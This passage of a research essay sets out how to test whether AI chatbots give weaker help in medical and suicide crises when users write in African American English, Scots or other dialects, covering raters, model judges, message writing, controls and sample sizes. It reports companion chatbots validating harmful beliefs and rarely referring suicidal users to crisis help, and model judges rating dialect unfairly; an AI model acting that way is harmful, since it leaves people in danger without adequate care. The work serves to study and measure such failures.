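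Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), checked an earlier version of the test against human judgment. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

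The clinicians disagreed 25% of the time overall, but 34% of the time on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, the area closest to crisis escalation. When two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm," because a different answer to one question can move a rating from one extreme to the other. A dialect gap in these ratings could therefore come from a few borderline judgments on a single question.

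The model judges also missed some serious failures. Of 106 cases the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, the four judges each identified between 82 and 90. They might miss a similar or larger share of dangerous replies to messages in dialect.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric together, which probably raised their agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found much less agreement (0.09 to 0.30, on a different statistic) among three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, partly because they had different views on how directive a model should be. The two studies used different rubrics and replies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the studies suggest that professional training alone doesn't produce consistent scores, and that narrow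 questions and practice on shared examples may help.

VERA-MH can't yet show whether chatbots treat dialects differently. It is in English, and its 100 simulated users mainly reflect people in the United States. Belli and colleagues left out race because a model playing a user of a given race might produce a stereotype. A model imitating AAE or Scots could do the same, so a dialect version would need messages from real speakers. It would also need other questions for emergencies like chest pain.

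### Why empathy needs its own score

A kind reply can still be dangerous. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran 960 simulated conversations about suicide with four general assistants and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. GPT-5.4 marked the replies with green flags for protective behavior and red flags for harmful behavior, and green flags could not cancel red ones. A reply that listened without judgment, for example, still got a red flag if it validated harmful beliefs.

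When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps listened without judgment about 60% as often as the general assistants, but their crisis referral rate was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Averaging the two measures would make the apps look much safer than they were. Grok 4.3 recognized the user's risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five red flags.

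The choice of cut-off also changed the results. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal shares of conversations with at least one red flag (46.7% and 48.3%), but their shares with five or more were further apart (10.0% and 16.7%). A dialect gap could similarly appear at one cut-off and disappear at another.

Liao and colleagues also rated a conversation green overall if it had no flags of either kind. They warn that green doesn't necessarily mean adequate crisis support. If dialect made an assistant's replies blander without making them openly harmful, the conversation could still be rated green, which would hide the problem. Their simulated users reflected Singapore's languages, including Singlish, but the study had no matching group that wrote only in standard English.

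Raters may also disagree about what respectful warmth sounds like. "I'm so sorry, honey" could comfort one person and sound condescending to another. A reply in Scots might seem friendly to one Scots speaker and mocking to another. Some people may not care much about warmth. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents rated the importance of seven qualities on a five-point scale. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average, at 4.46, and emotional warmth had the lowest, at 3.99.

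A rubric can reduce this disagreement by splitting empathy into acknowledgment and tone. Most raters could agree on whether the reply acknowledged the father's refusal or the writer's fear. Whether its tone was respectful is more subjective, so researchers should report how much the raters differed on it.

### Should clinicians or dialect speakers rate the replies?

A fair rubric needs both clinicians and dialect speakers, but for different criteria. Clinicians are better able to judge how urgently someone needs care and whether the suggested steps are safe. Dialect speakers can explain what the message means and judge whether the reply sounds condescending.

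Dialect speakers should agree on the facts in each message before clinicians decide what a good reply should contain. Suppose "His chest been hurting," with a stressed "been," means the pain started long ago, but a clinician unfamiliar with this usage thinks the pain is new. The clinician would then mark down an assistant that had understood the message correctly. If the speakers can't agree on when the pain began, the best reply may take the more dangerous meaning seriously and ask when it started.

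The same people should also rate both replies in a pair. Otherwise, a gap could come from one group of raters being stricter, as may have happened in Fleisig and colleagues' study. Many AAE speakers also use standard English, so they could rate both.

Researchers shouldn't average clinicians' scores with dialect speakers' scores. If clinicians gave a reply 5 out of 5 for safety and dialect speakers gave it 2 out of 5 for respect, an average of 3.5 would hide both the good advice and the insulting tone.

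### Can a model judge dialect fairly?

Researchers use model judges because human rating is slow. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people took roughly 80 to 170 hours to rate the replies in 1,000 conversations. The model judges in that study broadly followed the human ratings but gave higher scores. If a judge raised scores equally for both dialects, the gap between them would remain, unless so many replies reached the top score that the difference disappeared. If it raised scores more for one dialect, it could create a gap or hide one.

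A judge may also share the assistant's mistakes. If both misread new pain as old, the judge will approve a reply that suggests a routine appointment, and the scores will hide the worst failures. Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. The four judges in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed with one another at 0.78, but models trained on similar text could agree because they make the same error.

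A preference for standard English could bias scores in the other direction. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred to continue AAE text in standard English, so a judge might mark down a reply for repeating the user's own words. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which also score replies, were less accurate in AAE. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges comparing answers in two languages favored the more widely used one, and this seemed to be only partly because text in that language was more predictable to the model. That study compared languages, not dialects. Most replies to dialect messages are in standard English, so the greater risk is probably that the user's message affects how the judge scores the reply.

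Models can show more bias when they rate messages side by side than when they rate them separately. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate tweets in AAE and standard English both ways, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap in ratings with Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which is higher when the gap is larger or more consistent. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* was about 52% larger on average when the model rated the tweets side by side. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side comparison increased the gap further for two of the three models.

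Some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase when the dialects were unnamed. The models were also judging tweets, not replies to people in crisis, so we can't use the 52% figure to estimate how biased a judge of crisis replies would be. Still, the result is a good reason to have the judge score each reply separately and to leave out labels such as "AAE speaker."

Researchers could go further and hide the user's dialect from the judge, but they have to decide how much of the message to remove.

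| What the judge sees | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | The user's message can't bias the judge | It can't tell whether the reply fits the message |
| The reply and a standard English version of the message | It can check the reply against the facts | It can't judge whether the tone suits the writer, and the translation may contain errors |
| The reply and the original message | It has the full context | It may misread the dialect or react to it |

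The second option seems best for rating urgency and specificity, as long as dialect speakers have checked the standard English version. That version should state the writer's country if the original makes it clear, so that the judge can tell whether a hotline is reachable. Dialect speakers could rate tone from the original message. Under any of these options, a reply might still hint at the user's dialect by quoting their words or giving a Scottish phone number.

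Researchers can test a judge by showing it the same reply twice, once with the standard English message and once with the dialect version. If it gives the reply 4.2 points with one and 3.9 with the other, the 0.3-point difference comes from the judge, since the reply hasn't changed. The test only works for replies that suit both messages equally well. It also wouldn't reveal a mistake that the judge makes with both versions, so clinicians would still need to check some scores.

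### Is more referral always better?

A rubric that counts referrals assumes that more of them make a better reply. Some of the people most likely to receive those referrals don't seem to share that view. Varadarajan and colleagues asked their participants to rank six possible replies to someone who was thinking about suicide and partly wanted to act on it. Three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person. The other three kept the conversation going or adapted to the user. For each participant, the researchers calculated:

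Preference for handoff = average rank of the three conversational replies − average rank of the three handoff replies

Since first place has a rank of 1, a positive score means the participant preferred handoff. The score ranges from −3 to +3. It averaged +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had, and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers. On average, then, the people at highest risk ranked the two kinds of reply about equally.

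The most popular reply overall acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. One participant feared that going into the hospital would leave nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's. A reply that asked about that problem might help more than another phone number.

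Clinicians could reasonably answer that the response people prefer may not keep them safe. Someone who wants to die may reject help because of the same hopelessness that puts them in danger. Varadarajan and colleagues also say that their rankings, which concern a hypothetical disclosure, don't predict safety or effectiveness in a real crisis. A low preference for handoff is therefore a poor reason to leave out urgent help when someone intends to die tonight, but it better justifies scoring how the reply offers that help and whether it responds to the person's objections.

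In the survey, participants whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support were not clearly more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These associations rely on participants' memory, and people who already had supportive friends may have received or remembered more such suggestions. But a rubric that counted only hotlines and professionals would miss these suggestions.

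About 77% of the participants were white, and the survey didn't ask about dialect, so the results may not hold for AAE speakers. Fear of police or involuntary treatment could make some of them even more wary of handoff. If an assistant gave AAE writers more emergency numbers than other people with the same problem, a simple count would make this look like better service, though it might be over-triage. A better rubric would require urgent help when the message describes immediate danger. In less urgent cases, it would give credit for one suitable referral but not for additional ones, and record unnecessary emergency advice as a separate error.

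## How would a fair test be built?

In the missing experiment, researchers would describe many emergencies to an assistant, each in both standard English and a stigmatized dialect, and compare how strongly the replies urge the person to get help. The hardest part is writing the messages. If they don't resemble what speakers write, the test could find a gap that no real user would face, or miss one that affects many of them.

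### Converting messages with rules

The cheapest method is to use Multi-VALUE, the program that Harvey's and Pan's teams used. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) built it by turning 189 grammatical features from 50 dialects into rules, based on an atlas in which linguists record how common each feature is. The program analyzes a standard English sentence, then applies the chosen dialect's rules one by one. It applies obligatory features every time, rare ones 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time.

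Native speakers found most of the individual rules reliable. Of the 92 rules that enough people had checked, 55 were always right and the rest were right more than 81% of the time. But errors add up when a sentence contains several changes. If each change were right 95% of the time, a question with eight changes would be free of errors only 66% of the time. For whole questions in Indian English, accuracy was 66.1%. The check on African American English (AAE) was limited, since only one of the 72 raters spoke the urban variety.

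Rule-based text can exaggerate a dialect. *VALUE* (2022), which describes an earlier set of rules for AAE, acknowledges that the density of dialect features may look exaggerated. An older model scored 77.2 on questions in standard English, 70.8 on Multi-VALUE's versions, and 72.3 after Indian English speakers corrected those versions, so the uncorrected questions overstated the loss by 1.5 points. Adding more dialect features also doesn't necessarily make text seem more authentic. In *DiaLLM* (2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues trained models to write in three regional varieties, and the method that most strongly favored dialect features did not produce the text that people judged most dialectal.

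Rules can also miss what makes a dialect difficult for a model. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the original problems to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. Rule-based AAE caused a smaller drop, even when the rules added as many dialect features as they could. The speakers had also changed phrases that no rule covered. For example, they replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up." Multi-VALUE's grammar rules also wouldn't change "he's high" to "he faded."

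The Indian English and AAE results are in opposite directions, perhaps because the Indian English speakers only corrected a program's output while the AAE speakers rewrote the text themselves. Researchers therefore can't assume they know the direction of a rule-based test's error and adjust for that error.

### Translating with a language model

A language model can change vocabulary as well as grammar when it translates text into a dialect. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences in each of five dialects and had it translate 12 sets of test questions into each. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations, with average scores above 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality.

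A fluent translation may contain very little dialect, though. For one set of logic questions, researchers discarded 73.6% of the Indian English translations because they were so close to the original, compared with 0.4% of the AAE ones. Discarding them makes the test harder but also less realistic, since many Indians write English that is close to the standard.

Model translations may also be unusually easy for other models to understand. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on the same questions, translated from English into other languages by either people or a language model. On one reading test, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the model's. Using only the model's translations would have shown a gap of 1.1 points instead of 4.7. The paper compares languages, not dialects, but a model's version of AAE or Scots could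 hide a gap in the same way.

When models write AAE from scratch, they use some of its features too often and others too rarely. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* reports that in imitation tweets, Llama 3 used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people. In imitation interviews, the models also added mentions of absent fathers, gangs and poverty, and details like these could change what a crisis message is about. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, found that chatbots told to use AAE relied most on respelling words to suggest pronunciation. An assistant might treat those respellings as typos.

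### Having speakers write the messages

Native speakers should write the main set of messages. Rule-based versions would be a useful supplement for testing the effect of a single feature, such as a missing "is."

Researchers could give writers who use both varieties a list of facts: the father is 58, his chest began to hurt at about eight this morning, he is sweating heavily, and he refuses to go to the hospital. Each writer could then write one message in each variety, in random order, as they would type it to an assistant. Translating finished sentences would tie them to the original wording. The instructions should ask for the same formality and the same amount of swearing in both messages, since differences in these weakened the comparison between paired tweets in earlier research. For Scots, writers should produce separate versions in full Scots and in Scottish English.

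The test also needs many writers, because if three people wrote all the AAE messages, the results would partly reflect their individual habits. Lin and colleagues had a second AAE speaker edit each rewritten problem to make it sound natural, then had people who didn't speak AAE check that no essential information had changed. Those steps would work here too, but a clinician would also need to check the crisis messages.

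Clinicians who know the dialect should confirm that both versions of each message are equally serious. There is some precedent for involving them. In *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* (Lee, Chang and Yang, 2025), an African American nurse with more than ten years' experience guided the analysis of simulated AAE-speaking patients. In a crisis test, each clinician should see only one version of a message and decide how soon the person needs care. If clinicians answer "today" for the AAE version and "now" for the standard version, the writers should revise the pair.

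The clinicians will still disagree about some pairs, for instance because an unstressed "been" leaves the onset unclear. Removing all of these pairs would make the test cleaner but would lose the messages in which dialect is most likely to matter, so these pairs belong in a separate set.

The messages should include three kinds of case besides obvious emergencies:

- Non-urgent problems, some with words that sound alarming. "My daddy keep forgetting his vitamin pills" mentions pills but isn't an overdose.
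- Indirect disclosures, such as "I ain't gone be nobody problem after tonight."
- Borderline cases, where ChatGPT Health's advice was easiest to sway.

### Controls

If replies to the AAE messages are weaker, dialect is only one possible reason. Extra versions of each message can test the others.

| Control | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Informal standard English | "dads chest has been hurting since this morning n hes sweating loads" | The assistant responds less urgently to any casual message |
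| Standard English with typos | "My dad has had chset pain since this mroning" | Any unusual spelling confuses the assistant |
| A regional variety with little stigma, such as Australian English | "Dad's chest has been hurting since this morning and he's sweating heaps" | The assistant handles every regional variety worse |
| The same stated location in every version | "We're in Chicago" | The assistant guesses a different country and health system |

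A fair test should add typos to the standard English text until it is as hard for a model to predict as the dialect version. Lin and colleagues did this for AAE, and the two larger models they tested still did worse on the AAE versions, so unfamiliar-looking text wasn't the whole explanation.

If the gap appears for AAE but not for any of the controls, the assistant may have learned negative associations with AAE speakers, or it may misread AAE grammar in particular. The controls cannot separate these causes, but asking the assistant to restate the facts could help.

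### How many messages?

The sample size needed depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Suppose an assistant escalates correctly in 90% of standard English emergencies and 85% of dialect ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, called the test's power, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. In the sample-size formula, these choices give the multipliers 0.842 and 1.96, respectively.

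If the two groups of messages were unrelated, the calculation would be as follows, where 0.875 is the average success rate:

Messages per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686

Matched pairs are more efficient because both versions describe the same emergency, so an unusually hard case affects both. Only pairs with different outcomes reveal a gap. Suppose that in 8% of pairs only the standard English reply escalates correctly, and in 3% only the dialect reply does. The outcomes then differ in 11% of pairs, and the gap is still five points:

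Pairs = [1.96 × √0.11 + 0.842 × √(0.11 − 0.05²)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 343

*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses the same formula to plan a comparison of two nutrition screening tools. The usual analysis for such data, McNemar's test, checks whether the pairs with different outcomes split evenly. In the dialect test, about 27 pairs would favor standard English and 10 would favor the dialect. Calculations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* show that the ordinary version of the test needs fewer pairs than the "exact conditional" version.

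The 11% is a guess, and the number of pairs needed depends heavily on it. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, the limits given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* imply that between 5% and 22% of pairs would have different outcomes. The test would need about 155 pairs at 5% and 689 at 22%, where pairing does not reduce the number needed. A small pilot would give a better estimate.

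A dialect test has to check for differences in both directions, because several studies found that models gave some minority groups more urgent advice. Testing only for worse replies would reduce the requirement to about 270 pairs, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* considers such a one-sided test reasonable when researchers expect a particular direction. Testing AAE, Scots and Indian English together would raise the two-sided requirement to about 458 pairs per dialect, if researchers divide the 5% error rate among the three.

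### Why repeated runs don't count as new messages

Assistants vary their answers, so researchers should send each message more than once. But ten replies to one message about chest pain reveal very little about overdoses, or about how another person would describe chest pain. If replies to the same message are similar, the number of independent observations is roughly:

Total replies ÷ [1 + (runs per message − 1) × correlation between runs]

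With 343 messages, ten runs each, and a correlation of 0.8 between replies to the same message, the 3,430 replies provide only about as much information as 418 independent ones. Treating all 3,430 as independent could make a chance difference look like strong evidence.

De Timmerman and colleagues avoided this mistake in their test of AAE grammar. They ran each query five times, combined the answers by majority vote, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole conversation excerpts. But majority voting would be a poor choice for emergencies. An assistant that missed a heart attack in two runs out of five would get full credit, yet a real user usually sees only one reply. Recording the share of runs that escalate correctly would keep those failures in the results.

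### What would count as "no difference"?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that replies are equally good. The ChatGPT Health study, for example, had a wide confidence interval for race. Even with 343 pairs, an observed difference of zero could have a 95% confidence interval extending about 3.5 points either way.

To claim that dialect makes no meaningful difference, researchers have to decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would consider unimportant. They can make the claim only if the confidence interval rules out a bigger loss. If they chose the margin after seeing the results, they could pick one that the results satisfied.

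If the true gap were zero and 11% of pairs still had different outcomes, it would take about 345 pairs to rule out a loss of more than five points, and about 2,160 to rule out a loss of more than two. The five-point margin is hard to defend because it would allow almost the same fall, from 90% to 85%, that the study was designed to detect. Clinicians and dialect speakers should both help choose the margin, which could reasonably be smaller for a heart attack than for a sprained ankle. To claim that the replies are equivalent, the study would also have to rule out a meaningful increase in unnecessary emergency advice.

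### A stricter threshold or poorer understanding?

If an assistant escalates fewer dialect emergencies, it may require stronger evidence before telling those writers to call an ambulance. Or it may be worse at distinguishing their emergencies from their minor problems. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using both hits, which are emergencies correctly escalated, and false alarms, which are minor problems escalated unnecessarily:

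*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. A higher *d′* means the assistant better distinguishes urgent messages from non-urgent ones, and a higher *c* means it has a stricter threshold for escalating.

| Invented result | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
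|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Dialect, stricter threshold | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Dialect, poorer discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

If the test had no non-urgent messages, the two dialect results would look identical, because both have an 80% hit rate. In the last row, *c* also changes although the false alarm rate doesn't, because *c* is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between urgent and non-urgent messages, and that midpoint moves when the assistant has more trouble telling them apart.

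With 343 urgent and 343 non-urgent messages in each variety, a drop in discrimination from 2.12 to 1.68 would be about 2.7 times its standard error, even without pairing. Detecting a smaller drop would take more messages.

Both problems can occur together. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* used this method on 168 emergency physicians who decided whether to transfer injured patients to a trauma center. Many distinguished poorly between the cases, and most also had a high threshold for transfer.

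Setting a stricter threshold requires instructing the assistant to escalate sooner. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the instructions given to 13 models and measured how well they refused unsafe requests. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering. Their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less. The evidence is more limited for current models, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received at most 30 requests.

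A general instruction might not close the gap, though. If it lowered both thresholds in the invented example enough to bring dialect hits to 90%, standard English hits would rise to about 96%, and standard English false alarms would rise from 20% to 34%. To close the gap, the developer would need to make the two thresholds equal.

If a model is worse at telling emergencies from non-emergencies in a dialect, it needs to understand that dialect better, for example through training on dialect messages that clinicians have labeled correctly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on judging when using a tool was sensible, such as running a humidifier in a dry room. Adjusting the models' internal activations changed how readily they recommended acting. Training on correct answers improved their judgments but also shifted their threshold for recommending action,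 so developers would have to measure both again after any such training. Neither experiment involved medical emergencies, so these remedies still need testing on crisis messages.

### Testing assistants as people use them

The test should use current assistants through their ordinary apps, since developer interfaces can leave out the crisis classifiers and helpline banners. Researchers should record the banner and the written reply separately. Sending the same messages through the developer interface as well would help show whether a gap between dialects comes from the model or from something the company added to the app.

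A single run on one assistant would require 3,430 conversations, because each of the 343 urgent and 343 non-urgent messages is tested in standard English, one dialect and the first three control versions. That is nearly five times as many prompts as Harvey and colleagues entered by hand. Researchers with less time could test the standard English and dialect versions in the app and the controls through the developer's interface.

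Each message needs a new conversation, with memory turned off. Otherwise, a run of emergencies could make the assistant more likely to treat the next message as an emergency too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), telling models that 80% of a set of texts came from AI, instead of 20%, often made them much more likely to label a text as AI-written, with little change in their ability to distinguish AI text from human text.

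The conversations should also continue for several turns, because an assistant may begin with a question or give up after a refusal. Writers can prepare follow-up messages in both varieties, such as "He still ain't going" and "He still isn't going." If the assistant asks when the pain began, both users should give the same answer. Researchers can then score the first reply on its own and check whether the assistant has given clear emergency advice by the third. They should send both versions of a message close together, so that an update to the assistant is unlikely to affect only one.
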